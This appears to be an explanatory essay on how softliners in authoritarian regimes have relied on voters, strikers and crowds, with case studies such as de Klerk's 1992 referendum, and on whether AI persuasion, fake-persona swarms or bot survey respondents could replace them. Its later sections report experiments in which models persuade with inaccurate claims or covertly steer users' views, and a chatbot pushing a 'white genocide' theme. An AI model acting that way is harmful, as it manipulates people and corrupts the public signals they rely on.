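# What popular allies gave regime softliners, and whether AI could replace it

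## Softliners, hardliners and what a popular ally supplies

In an authoritarian regime, generals, ministers, party officials, police chiefs and favoured businesses usually share power, and they disagree about how to keep it. Political scientists use "softliner" for a member who favours opening the regime, out of conviction or to survive, and "hardliner" for one who would keep it closed, by force if needed. The terms are translations of the Spanish *blandos* and *duros*, and they spread with research on how the dictatorships of southern Europe and Latin America ended in the 1970s and 1980s.

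Softliners have often needed help from ordinary people to defeat hardliners in their own regime. Voters have helped in referendums, miners by striking, and crowds by standing between mutinous soldiers and the troops sent against them. These people are popular allies, meaning citizens, organised or not, whose action helps one faction of a regime against another. They get something in return, because a softliner who needs a crowd has to offer it a reason to turn out.

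Artificial intelligence could upset that bargain. If software can persuade, monitor, administer and guard, a politician inside the regime may get from it what only citizens used to provide. Or the ruling group may be able to outlast a strike or demonstration that would once have brought it down. Some writers go further and argue that AI could end rulers' dependence on people altogether. Judging these claims requires knowing fairly precisely what citizens provided.

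### Who counts as a softliner

O'Donnell and Schmitter (1986), in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule*, gave the definitions that most later work starts from. Guillermo O'Donnell, an Argentine, knew the subject first-hand. *Guillermo O'Donnell's 'Thoughtful Wishing' about Democracy and Regime Change* (Biekart, 2015) recounts that he was running a research centre in Buenos Aires around the time of the 1976 coup, when both the army and left-wing guerrillas threatened him, and that he moved to Brazil in 1979 largely for his family's safety. Laurence Whitehead, who edited the wider project with O'Donnell and Schmitter, later said that one idea setting it apart from much earlier writing was that a regime is better seen as a coalition of actors with differing interests.

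Hardliners, in O'Donnell and Schmitter's account, believe that authoritarian rule can and should last. Some reject democratic forms outright, while others would put up a democratic façade and keep the hierarchy intact behind it. Some hardliners are opportunists who care about their offices and their share of the spoils, but a core regard democracy as a sickness and think they have a mission to cure it. Getting the opportunists to accept a transition would mostly be a matter of offering them enough. No offer would win over the core, and O'Donnell and Schmitter expect them to keep plotting even after a democracy is in place.

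The definition of softliners is odder because it depends on a change in expectations. In a regime's early "reactive" phase, a softliner may be indistinguishable from a hardliner, as ready to use repression and as tolerant of what the security agencies do. They differ once the softliner comes to expect that the regime will need some form of electoral legitimation in the foreseeable future. The softliner also thinks the regime cannot wait too long to restore some freedoms if the eventual vote is to convince moderate opponents and foreign opinion.

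O'Donnell and Schmitter trace dictatorships' need for elections to a change after 1945. Between the world wars, fascist and corporatist rulers could present their system as a permanent improvement on parliaments. After 1945 that claim no longer worked, so authoritarian rulers excused dictatorship by promising democracy later. Softliners are the regime insiders who take this promise seriously or recognize that everyone else does.

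Softliners need not favour democracy to act this way. Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, found few true democrats among the people who started these openings. Most wanted what he calls liberalisation, an easing of repression within the existing regime, and hoped to stop short of democratisation, a move to a different regime. O'Donnell and Schmitter describe some softliners who already have what they wanted from authoritarian rule and would gladly retire with it, some who want a limited opening that protects their posts, and some who think they could succeed as elected politicians.

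Not every quarrel inside a regime sets softliners against hardliners. Mainwaring gives the example of nationalists who object to an open-market economic policy but not to dictatorship. Their dissent still gives the opposition room to mobilise, and he thinks this is roughly what happened in Argentina between 1969 and 1973. The broader term is factional rival, which covers any insider who competes with the regime's dominant group, whether or not they want democracy. The distinction matters for whether AI could replace a popular ally, because a softliner who expects to need electoral legitimation needs actual citizens at some point, while a rival who only wants the top job may be glad to do without them.

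### Why a softliner is weak alone

O'Donnell and Schmitter observe that hardliners tend to have more influence in a regime's first years, especially where it took power in a severe crisis. They also usually control the police, the army and the files. Softliners have a problem with timing as well. The best moment to open a regime is when it is doing well, because its leaders can hope to turn success into votes, but the softliners' colleagues then see no reason to risk anything. Softliners mostly get a hearing after things have gone wrong, when the regime has less popularity left to turn into votes.

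Brazil's military regime, which lasted from 1964 to 1985, is an unusually clear example of why insiders look for help outside. It built a national intelligence service, the SNI, with a range of functions unknown in any democracy. Stepan and Fitzpatrick (1985), in *Civil-Military Relations and Democracy*, reported that by the end of the regime many professional officers felt that the SNI kept dossiers on them and influenced their promotions for its own bureaucratic reasons. According to Stepan (2020), in *Rethinking Military Politics*, first published in 1988, military leaders had strengthened the intelligence services to consolidate their hold on government, then found those services a formidable threat and sought allies against them in civilian society. The generals did this more to protect themselves than out of any fondness for the public.

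A failed challenge can mean prison or death. Philippe Schmitter's earlier paper, *Speculations about the Prospective Demise of Authoritarian Regimes and Its Possible Consequences*, draws on Machiavelli to work through the risks. Machiavelli's innovator makes enemies of everyone who benefits from the old order and gets only lukewarm support from those who might benefit from the new one. Schmitter adds that the insiders most responsible for a regime may turn violent even against fellow beneficiaries who look ready to compromise. However, *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account*, an article on the news site Talking Points Memo, cites an estimate that 40% of coup conspirators get off fairly lightly. Many lose rank or office without a trial, and governments favour exile, which discourages the plotters' supporters from mobilising.

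Insiders also face a problem of numbers, which Adam Przeworski described in a working paper for the same research project, *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*. Suppose that a move towards liberalisation succeeds if *k* insiders join it. An insider who moves with fewer than *k* − 1 others can expect to suffer for it, while one who moves with at least *k* − 1 others joins the winning side and is rewarded. Staying put is safe if too few others move, but a mistake if enough do. Since neither choice is always safe, what insiders do depends less on what they want than on what they expect others to do, and those expectations can change within days.

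Przeworski concludes that a regime begins to crack when some members of the ruling bloc look outside it for support. Scholars still disagree about whether elites or masses bring about transitions, but insiders who seek outside support must hope to gain something from it.

### What popular allies supply

Popular allies can bring a softliner six things:

- Votes give a softliner a mandate, which is support shown in a ballot that other power holders accept as real.
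- Strikes cut off production, transport or revenue that the dominant faction needs, and so put a price on each week of refusal.
- Crowds can shield defectors, the officials, officers and soldiers who have stopped obeying the dominant faction or changed sides, so that hardliners cannot reach them without bloodshed in public.
- Conscripts and junior officials can disobey, which leaves hardliners giving orders that nobody carries out.
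- A large protest can serve as a public signal of weakness, one that everyone sees and knows that everyone else has seen.
- The threat of worse to come, such as a revolt, lets a softliner offer reform to frightened colleagues as the cheaper way out.

The public signal matters because of Przeworski's counting problem. He lists several events that signal to insiders that a move may be coming: the approaching death of a founding leader, an economic crisis, strong foreign pressure, mass unrest or mass non-compliance. He argues that lost legitimacy belongs on the list only when it is more than a change in private states of mind. Officials who privately despise the regime can't tell from their own feelings what their colleagues think, but they can all see a ​square full of protesters at the same time. Leaders, meanwhile, tend to mistake the absence of visible opposition for consent. Mainwaring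 repeats Whitehead's example of President Banzer of Bolivia, who began an electoral transition in November 1977 with no sense of having lost anything.

A threat carried out against one ruler can push another, far away, to reform. In December 1989 a military coup toppled Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania, who had resisted any reform. A firing squad shot him on Christmas Day, and television showed the body. Way (2011) describes how this affected Julius Nyerere, the leader of Tanzania's single-party regime, who had been visiting Romania and decided to begin a move to multiparty rule. "When you see your neighbour being shaved, you should wet your beard," he told a journalist. This fits Schmitter's general rule that rulers hang on, however badly they govern, until somebody plausibly threatens them with physical harm or the forcible loss of what they have, though they can see a threat coming and give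 up a share early. Events abroad can also lead rulers to tighten control, and Way suspected that the Arab uprisings of 2011 might in the end do more for authoritarian retrenchment than the events of 1989 had.

Popular allies also protect a softliner who is already in office. O'Donnell and Schmitter call the dealings between softliners and opposition "coup poker". At first the softliners can threaten to call off the opening unless the opposition accepts modest terms. This threat weakens as it becomes obvious that a hardliner coup would have to overthrow the softliners too. Both sides then want to prevent a coup, and every additional group that organises makes repression look riskier to the plotters. O'Donnell and Schmitter therefore advise the regime's opponents to step up their activity as the feared coup approaches, which they admit contradicts nearly all the advice such people receive.

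The advice comes with stated limits. If the opposition threatens the armed forces' chain of command, the unity of the country or private property, or if violence becomes widespread, even mild members of the regime will decide they are better off repressing the opposition than tolerating it. This is in tension with the list above, because disobedient conscripts directly threaten the chain of command. One of the most powerful things popular allies can offer is therefore also one of the most likely to send a softliner back to the hardliners.

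Much therefore depends on which citizens the softliner is dealing with. Przeworski's later account, according to the reading notes at adambrown.info, has four players: hardliners and reformers inside the regime, and moderates and radicals outside it. A reformer can bargain with moderates, who still have to keep the radicals from frightening everyone. The moderates expect something in return. Mainwaring notes that military leaders who ally with civilian elites to ward off a hardliner coup give those elites more responsibility and influence. Rulers can lose even more by holding elections. O'Donnell and Schmitter list rulers who opened the polls and found they had overestimated their support, including the Argentine military in 1973, the Brazilian generals in 1974 and the Uruguayan junta in 1980.

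Popular action may achieve very little without a softliner able to use it. IEMed's *Mediterranean Yearbook 2014* (2014) argues that peaceful protest in Syria could have led to a transition only through a coalition of softliners and opposition that pushed the hardliners aside, but that the softliners were sidelined instead. Przeworski had already argued more generally that when unrest meets a cohesive ruling bloc, physical force decides the outcome.

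### What a challenge is worth

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a softliner values winning a challenge at 10, losing at −10 and doing nothing at 0. If the chance of winning is *p*, the expected value of a challenge is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 50%. At 20% it is 2 − 8, or −6, so a sensible softliner keeps quiet. At 60% it is 6 − 4, or +2, so the challenge is worth making.

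Allies may also be able to protect a softliner who fails. A crowd might keep the police away from the house, or a following might be so large that the hardliners settle for a quiet dismissal. If the odds of success are again 20% but protection cuts a failed softliner's loss from 10 to 2, the expected value is 2 − 1.6, or +0.4. That is barely positive, but the break-even chance of success has dropped from one in two to one in six. Allies therefore help both by raising the odds of success and by reducing the loss from failure, and either may be enough on its own.

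Coups provide the closest real success rate to compare with the 20% used here, but the match is imperfect because many coup plotters are hardliners. Timoneda, in work on how failed coups affect dictatorships, reports that coup makers fail more often than not, though the split in that dataset is close to even. That success rate is far above 20%, but plotters who rate their chances at 20% mostly never try, so the record probably overstates a typical dissatisfied insider's odds. The estimate of light punishments can also be included. If 40% of failed challengers lose 2 and the rest lose 10, the average loss is 6.8 and a challenge with a 20% chance of success is still worth about −3.4, so occasional leniency is no substitute for reliable protection.

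Przeworski classes softliners as risk-averse and hardliners as insensitive to risk, so an expected gain of +0.4 might not persuade anyone to act. But doing nothing can be worth less than 0. In his scheme, an insider who does nothing while enough others act ends up on the losing side, and one who does nothing before a revolution may do even worse. If a looming revolt makes inaction worth −7, the unprotected 20% gamble at −6 becomes the better choice, even though neither the odds nor the penalty for failure has improved. This explains why rulers who fear a revolt sometimes take risks that more confident rulers refuse.

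### Where AI comes in

For each resource on the list, and in each historical case, whether AI would change the outcome depends on the answers to three questions. Can AI perform the function? Would the rival or the dominant faction control it? Would the people the rival has to convince believe the result?

Judging whether AI could replace a popular ally requires a narrow description of what the ally does for a softliner. Strikers may be angry, but they help a softliner by stopping work. A crowd at a barracks gate helps by giving soldiers a reason not to shoot. A system that imitates popular support with a million furious messages or a convincing film of a full square may not have either effect.

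The dominant faction would normally control a new system for monitoring or administration, because it runs the ministries, signs the contracts and has its own people in charge of the files. A rival would need some way around them. Brazil's experience suggests that formal ownership may not secure control for long, since the officers who built up the SNI came to fear it. The civilian administration that replaced them in 1985 accepted the service's help and left it in place.

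Some of the resources a popular ally supplies depend heavily on belief, and others hardly at all. A miners' strike stops the coal whatever anyone thinks of the miners. A mandate depends almost entirely on belief. Generals and ministers give way to a vote because they think real citizens cast it, and if they come to suspect that software manufactured the support, even genuine support may lose its force. A public signal requires still more, because each insider has to believe it and also believe that the others do.

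The answers can point to two different effects. AI replaces a resource when it gives the rival what popular allies used to give. It neutralises a resource when it lets the dominant faction ignore what popular allies do. Suppose a rail strike would raise a rival's chances from 20% to 60%. If the rival controls software that can halt the trains, AI has replaced the strike. The challenge is worth +2, and the rival owes the railway workers nothing. If the dominant faction can run trains without railway workers, AI has neutralised the strike. The workers can still walk out, but the rival's chances stay at 20%, the challenge is worth −6 and the rival does not attempt it. The workers lose their bargaining power in both cases, but the government may fall in the first and survives in the second.

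The two effects may not be equally likely for the same resource, and the difference is largest for disobedience. To neutralise it, the dominant faction needs machines that can do enough of what conscripts and clerks do. To replace it, a rival would have to make the hardliners' own machines refuse orders, which would take a saboteur, or the company or state that builds, hosts or updates them.

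## Votes: South Africa's 1992 referendum

In February 1992 F. W. de Klerk, the president of South Africa, had a parliamentary majority, a state broadcaster and formal command of the army, but he still needed a vote to continue his reforms. His National Party had governed since 1948 through apartheid, a system of white rule that gave black South Africans, most of the population, no vote in national elections. In February 1990 he had lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main black liberation movement, and released Nelson Mandela from prison. Formal talks on a new constitution opened in December 1991.

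De Klerk was a late convert to reform. Sussman (2003), in *The referendum in F.W. de Klerk's war of manoeuvre*, describes how he led the cabinet's conservatives in a 1986 dispute over reform. A former official told Sussman that de Klerk had set serious reform back by three or four years. He fits O'Donnell and Schmitter's warning that early softliners can look just like hardliners. His conservative reputation later helped him calm white voters.

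Most of the hardliners de Klerk faced were outside his own party, which Sussman found was not deeply divided over reform. The Conservative Party had broken away in 1982 and was now the official opposition in the white chamber of parliament. It had sympathisers in the civil service, the police and the army. The case therefore fits the softliner and hardliner pattern only if "the regime" means the whole white political class. That definition seems reasonable, since only white voters could remove de Klerk at the polls.

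### Why de Klerk called a vote

The Conservatives argued that de Klerk had no mandate for his reforms, and by-election results repeatedly supported their case. Sussman counts eight by-elections between the 1989 general election and the referendum, with swings to the Conservatives of between 5% and 27%. The National Party lost two seats in 1991. On 19 February 1992 it lost Potchefstroom, the university town where de Klerk had studied, by 9,746 votes to 7,606. The Christian Science Monitor's *De Klerk Calls Test Vote on Apartheid, Threatens to Resign* (1992) reported that ruling-party officials now worried that their legislators in vulnerable seats would defect. Each defection would make the next one safer, so Przeworski's counting problem was now working against a softliner.

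De Klerk announced the referendum the following day and promised that he and his government would resign if they lost. Sussman's central argument is that de Klerk chose a referendum to avoid a general election, which he might well have lost. One analyst had predicted a Conservative majority of 10 to 12 seats. If a constituency split 45% Conservative, 40% National Party and 15% Democratic Party, the small liberal party, the Conservatives would win the seat, but the same voters would back negotiations by 55 to 45. Vote splitting does not fully explain the National Party's losses, since it lost one of the 1991 seats even though the liberals had stood aside. Recession and drought also hurt the party.

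Sussman found at least 23 earlier public pledges of a referendum by de Klerk and his chief negotiator, who had planned to put an agreed constitution to white voters in the second half of 1992. Because the vote was called early, voters had to decide on the principle of negotiation before anyone knew the terms.

According to Green Left's *Vote brings democracy a step closer in South Africa*, some of de Klerk's opponents on the left agreed that he had engineered his own defeat in Potchefstroom, where the government announced 4,000 teacher redundancies two days before the poll. The timing was strange, but de Klerk had campaigned in the town himself. He later told Sussman that his own legislators would have rejected a referendum if he had let them vote on it, so losing on purpose would have been a very risky way to get one.

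### The campaign and the result

The ballot asked whether voters supported "continuation of the reform process" that de Klerk had begun on 2 February 1990, "aimed at a new constitution through negotiation". The campaign lasted about three weeks, and the yes side had a large advantage. According to South African History Online, Anglo American, Shell, BP, Standard Bank and other companies canvassed their employees for a yes vote, and business leaders set up a fund that raised about a million rand. Australia threatened to restore sanctions and bar the national rugby team if the no side won. The European Parliament declared that a yes vote would speed up the end of sanctions on arms sales.

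The Conservative Party nearly boycotted the referendum. Its executive voted to do so because the party's hardliners expected to lose and hoped to weaken the mandate, but its legislators overruled the executive. After taking part, the party could complain about the campaign but could hardly disown the result.

The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa's Right Wing Flounders* reported that most political scientists expected between 54% and 65% to vote yes. On 17 March 1992 the yes side won 68.7% of the vote (1,924,186 to 875,619) on a turnout of about 85%, and carried 14 of the 15 voting regions. Analysts cited by South African History Online estimated that 62% of Afrikaans speakers voted yes, against 79% of English speakers. The Afrikaans-speaking vote mattered because the Conservatives claimed to speak for Afrikaners above all.

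The 3.3 million eligible voters were all white, and the country's 27 million black people had no vote. "I still cannot vote in my own country," Mandela said after the count, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Landslide White Vote Backs End to Apartheid* (1992). The regime's own electorate was the ally that rescued de Klerk. The ANC objected to a racial ballot but decided not to obstruct it, and Mandela persuaded the movement to support a yes vote because a no could have ended the talks. He also promised white civil servants that an ANC government would not dismiss them.

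After the vote the Conservatives could no longer claim that de Klerk had lost white voters' support. Sussman writes that they could then only join the talks or rebel, and that the choice split them. Andries Beyers, who had won Potchefstroom for the party in February, led a breakaway group that eventually entered negotiations. A few on the far right turned to violence, and in 1993 a right-wing gunman murdered Chris Hani, the leader of the South African Communist Party.

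The referendum gave de Klerk a clear majority but didn't settle what terms white voters would accept. He read it as approval for power-sharing and protection of minorities, while parts of the ANC read it as white consent to a settlement on almost any terms. His negotiators became more stubborn, and the talks collapsed in May 1992 over the size of the majority needed to approve a constitution. He had also given up two bargaining chips: the threat of a right-wing revolt among white voters, which he could no longer cite as a reason for the ANC to give way, and the promised white vote on the final deal, which he never held.

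### What the vote did inside the regime

De Klerk already had decent measurements of his support before the referendum. A poll cited in the Los Angeles Times' *De Klerk Stakes Job on Whites' Apartheid Vote* put white support for reform at 58%. Even Koos van der Merwe, a Conservative legislator, had assumed in a 1991 strategy document that his party could not win a referendum. The result barely differed from the previous general election, in which the parties that later backed a yes had taken about 68% of the vote. The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa's Landslide Vote Boosts De Klerk's Hand In Talks on Powersharing* noted that whites had voted closely on the party lines of 1989. A perfect private estimate of public opinion from AI would therefore have given de Klerk little that he lacked.

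De Klerk lacked a way to show that support to everyone at once. A nervous legislator who read a poll might believe it, but could not know whether colleagues did. After the referendum on 17 March, every legislator, general and foreign banker had seen the same result and knew that the others had seen it. In February, defecting to the Conservatives had looked like a way to save a seat, but now it looked like joining the losing side.

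The vote also gave officials a lawful reason to obey. Sussman cites the political analyst Steven Friedman, who argued that the ruling party's power rested on its control of the state, so it needed the consent of the civil service and the security forces. De Klerk put great effort into civil servants' pensions. After the referendum, an official who disliked the talks could still carry out instructions without feeling like a traitor, because white voters had approved the policy. It is hard to know how many officials reasoned this way.

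The vote also made the reforms harder to reverse. Hardliners had previously needed only to bring down a president whose mandate was in doubt, but now they would have had to override nearly two million white voters. Foreign governments and companies had also said in advance what they would do if the reforms stopped.

### Elections as public signals

Why would anyone with guns obey a count of ballots? Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, answer with a model in which the election has no legal force at all. It runs in four steps:

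1. A ruler has a true level of popularity, ω, which nobody observes directly. Citizens know only how much they personally like the ruler.
2. Everyone sees the election result, *e* = ω + *x* + ν, where *x* is fraud and ν is random error.
3. The ruler decides whether to leave or stay.
4. If the ruler stays, each citizen decides whether to protest. Protest is safer in a larger crowd, so the choice depends partly on what each citizen expects the others to do.

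A ruler who leaves gets a payoff *y*, between 0 and 1. One who stays gets 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of potential protesters who turn out. The ruler therefore leaves when the expected ρ is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.6, the ruler leaves when more than 40% of potential protesters are expected to turn out.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ruler gets 45% of the vote. If citizens expect one another to protest, perhaps 70% do, staying in power is worth only 0.3 to the ruler, and the ruler leaves. If they expect one another to stay at home, perhaps 10% protest, staying in power is worth 0.9, and the ruler remains. Both outcomes are stable, and the 45% vote share does not determine which one occurs. A legal rule such as "under half means you lose" can determine it, because it gives citizens an obvious threshold for expecting one another to protest. The ruler obeys the rule for fear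 of those protests, which never have to take place in a settled democracy.

Little and colleagues find that this tends to work when elections are informative and citizens are not too polarised. Otherwise each result leads to only one level of protest, and the result at which a ruler would actually leave may be far from the legal threshold. In their example, Algeria's 1991 parliamentary election, the Islamic Salvation Front won more than twice the vote of its nearest rival in the first round, and the army cancelled the second. They argue that the Front's lead was large enough to win under the rules but too small to make the army give way.

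The model also shows two ways technology could do damage. First, convincing fake support could make the result a worse guide to what other people think, as fraud does when citizens don't know its size and so can't subtract it. Second, if protest becomes more dangerous, for example because surveillance improves, a ruler can survive a worse result. If the danger rises enough, nobody will enforce the legal threshold.

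The roles were reversed in de Klerk's referendum, because the ruler had called the vote and the people who might have refused to accept the result were Conservatives, officers and officials. For them too, resisting was safer if others joined in, and the 69% yes vote meant that each of them could expect fewer others to do so.

### Spain in 1976 and Russia in 1991

Spain had used a referendum in a similar way after its dictator, Francisco Franco, died. Adolfo Suárez, whom King Juan Carlos had appointed prime minister, drafted a law providing for an elected parliament and got Franco's own parliament to pass it in November 1976, by 425 votes to 59. About 94% of voters approved it on 15 December, on a turnout of about 78%, although much of the democratic opposition had urged people to abstain. Officers had an unusually strong legal reason to obey, because Franco's constitutional laws required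 a referendum for such a change. Those who had sworn to uphold these laws could tell themselves they were still doing so. Some were never persuaded, and a group of them attempted a coup in February 1981.

Boris Yeltsin used votes to build his own mandate. In early 1991 he chaired the parliament of Russia, the largest Soviet republic, and was a rival of the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Deputies had elected Gorbachev, who had never stood in a popular election. Gorbachev called a referendum for 17 March 1991 on preserving the union. Russia's leaders added a question on whether the republic should have a directly elected president, and about 70% of those voting said yes. In June Yeltsin won the new post in the first round, taking about 57% of the vote against five opponents.

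De Klerk and Suárez used votes to defend offices they already held, whereas votes in Russia created a new office for Yeltsin, Gorbachev's rival. When hardliners detained Gorbachev in August 1991, Yeltsin could give orders as a president elected by the public, which Gorbachev had never been.

### Khatami's landslides

Mohammad Khatami, a reformist cleric, won Iran's presidency in May 1997 with about 69% of the vote, almost exactly de Klerk's share, and won again in 2001 with about 77%. His allies also won parliament in 2000. The whole adult population could vote, so on paper his mandate was far better than de Klerk's.

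But voters did not choose who held the most powerful offices. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, commanded the armed forces and appointed the head of the judiciary. He also chose half of the Guardian Council, a body of 12 clerics and jurists that can veto laws and bar candidates. Courts closed reformist newspapers. In 2002 Khatami proposed two bills, one to strengthen the presidency and one to curb the council's power over candidates, and the council blocked both. Before the parliamentary election of February 2004, it disqualified more than 2,000 candidates, including about 80 sitting members. Reformist deputies held a sit-in and many resigned, but no large crowd came to support them. The election went ahead, and conservatives won.

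The vote had convinced everyone in Tehran that Khatami was popular, but his opponents had little to fear from ignoring it. Students protested in July 1999 after police and vigilantes raided a university dormitory. As the unrest spread, Khatami distanced himself from the students, and commanders of the Revolutionary Guards warned him in a letter that their patience was running out. He may have been right that confrontation would end in bloodshed. But because he would not call people into the streets and could not command the men who might shoot them, he had no way to punish his opponents for overruling 20 million voters.

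For a vote to count, then, the winner needs some hold over the people who carry out orders, or allies who can punish defiance. De Klerk had both, though his hold on the army was weak. Two weeks before the referendum, The Christian Science Monitor's *South African Military Is Seen As Potential Threat to Negotiations* reported that a significant group of generals did not believe in the talks and that the president had no power base in the security forces. The vote did not win the generals over by itself. Carlin (1993), in *SA generals will defend black rule*, reported that the head of the armed forces refused to talk to the ANC's armed wing until late 1992. Covert operations were then publicly exposed, and there was a purge in December. Carlin counted six generals among those purged, and *The South African Defence Force and Political Reform* (1994) puts the total at 23 senior officers. The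 high command eventually made a bargain with the ANC, promising to serve the new government loyally if it carried out no purges and made no crippling budget cuts.

An opinion article in The Citizen, *How Constand Viljoen conned Madiba into believing in his SADF coup threat*, recounts that Viljoen, a retired general who led part of the white right, told the army chief, Georg Meiring, that they and their men could take the country in an afternoon. Meiring replied, "Yes, but what do we do the morning after?" After a coup, they would have had to govern a black majority that rejected them and a white minority that had voted by more than two to one to negotiate.

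## Manufactured consent: experiments with AI persuasion and fake publics

With today's AI, de Klerk could have used chatbots to try to persuade white voters one at a time in the weeks before the 1992 referendum. He could also have faked support by filling polls, petitions and comment pages with invented people, or announced a false result.

Persuasion would have left him dependent on the same people as before, because a voter persuaded by a chatbot still has to vote. AI used this way recruits popular allies but doesn't replace them. It might reduce what a politician needs to promise them, since he can persuade them instead. Simulated support and a false result don't require voters, but they do require an audience that cannot check them.

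### What moves opinion in experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The average chat moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Chatting was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

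The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or what looked like facts. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised its effect by 27% over simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the issue in the listener's own moral terms worked less well than that simple instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Extra training had a larger effect. One small, freely available model became about as persuasive as a leading commercial one once the researchers added a second model to pick the best of a dozen draft replies. A factional rival might therefore not need a ministry's computers or permission to use AI persuasion.

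The methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. When told to use facts, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was accurate in only 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, which moved initial opponents by an estimated 26.5 points, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to invent its facts was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that models asked for more and more facts run out of true ones and start inventing others, according to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*.

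Lin and colleagues, in a study published in Nature in December 2025, tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates as well as issues. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him according to Waldron, or 2.3 according to Polskie Radio. Similar chats moved opposition voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland. Chats about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the closest of these tests to a referendum, also had double-digit effects.

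About a third of the effect on candidate support remained a month later, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% remained after a month in their own study. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed participants for longer in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI beat both groups by about five points. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

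A rival who only needs to win a ballot can tolerate this decay, because a vote still counts if the voter later has second thoughts. The decay is a bigger problem for a rival who may need the same people to defend the result months later.

Defending a result also requires people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In the second, chatting with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition with their name and email address by 19.7 percentage points. The arguments that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who had not.

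This should help a softliner with wide but passive support, such as Khatami in 2004, more than one with little support. But signing a British petition takes a minute and carries little risk, while joining the deputies' sit-in in Tehran could have led to prison. We can't tell from the experiments whether a chatbot could persuade people to take that kind of risk.

### Getting voters to listen

All these participants had agreed, usually for money, to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered American voters, who used it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers instructed it to argue against some users' existing views on universal basic income, a regular government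 payment to everyone, but only when the subject could come up naturally.

Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A single openly persuasive chat moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a hypothetical ballot question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first was too imprecise to rule out zero.

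The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers paid people to use the assistant and added features to steer them towards economic topics. Even users who saw the arguments barely changed their views, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained discussion. The users in this group also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

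De Klerk's party lost Potchefstroom by 2,140 votes in February 1992. To win, it needed 1,071 of the 9,746 Conservative voters to switch. A 1-point effect on all of them would have switched about 97. A 21-point effect would have been enough, but only if about 5,100 Conservative voters, just over half, had talked to a chatbot arguing for de Klerk's side. Even that estimate is probably optimistic, because Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans hold firm views, while many white South Africans held firm views on apartheid.

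Whoever runs a popular chatbot could push a view harder but would be easier to catch. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The press noticed within days. A government that censors the press might get away with more, but the dominant faction would have that advantage, and it can also block a rival's chatbot. All the experiments described here took place in democracies, so they provide little evidence of how people would respond to a chatbot they suspected of reporting to the police.

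### Invented people

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) describes a more ambitious form of fakery. Its "swarm" is a set of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied language, adapt to the responses they get and need little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts often revealed themselves by posting the same text at the same time. A swarm could vary its slang, timing and photographs, making a few operators look like a broad public. Since people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, this false impression could change real opinions.

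Much of this is a forecast. The audience measurements that Schroeder and colleagues give come from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran by hand. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. AI would make such a campaign cheaper and faster, but more posts don't guarantee a wider audience. The newer pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that attract few human readers. Its likely target is the software that collects training text for chatbots. If so, it would have an effect only after developers retrain their models, which is too slow for most factional fights.

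Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. The reports show that operators think the method is worth trying, which is much weaker evidence that it works than a measured effect would be.

Swarms can also do harm without convincing anyone they represent a majority. Schroeder and colleagues describe thousands of AI personas abusing a politician or journalist until the target withdraws from public life. A faction could use this against a rival's best-known supporters, who may find the abuse just as unpleasant even if they know software wrote it.

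Opinion polls are another target. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers online surveys as an invented person. It remembers its earlier answers, types at a human pace and makes spelling mistakes that fit the person's level of education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls taken in the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign.

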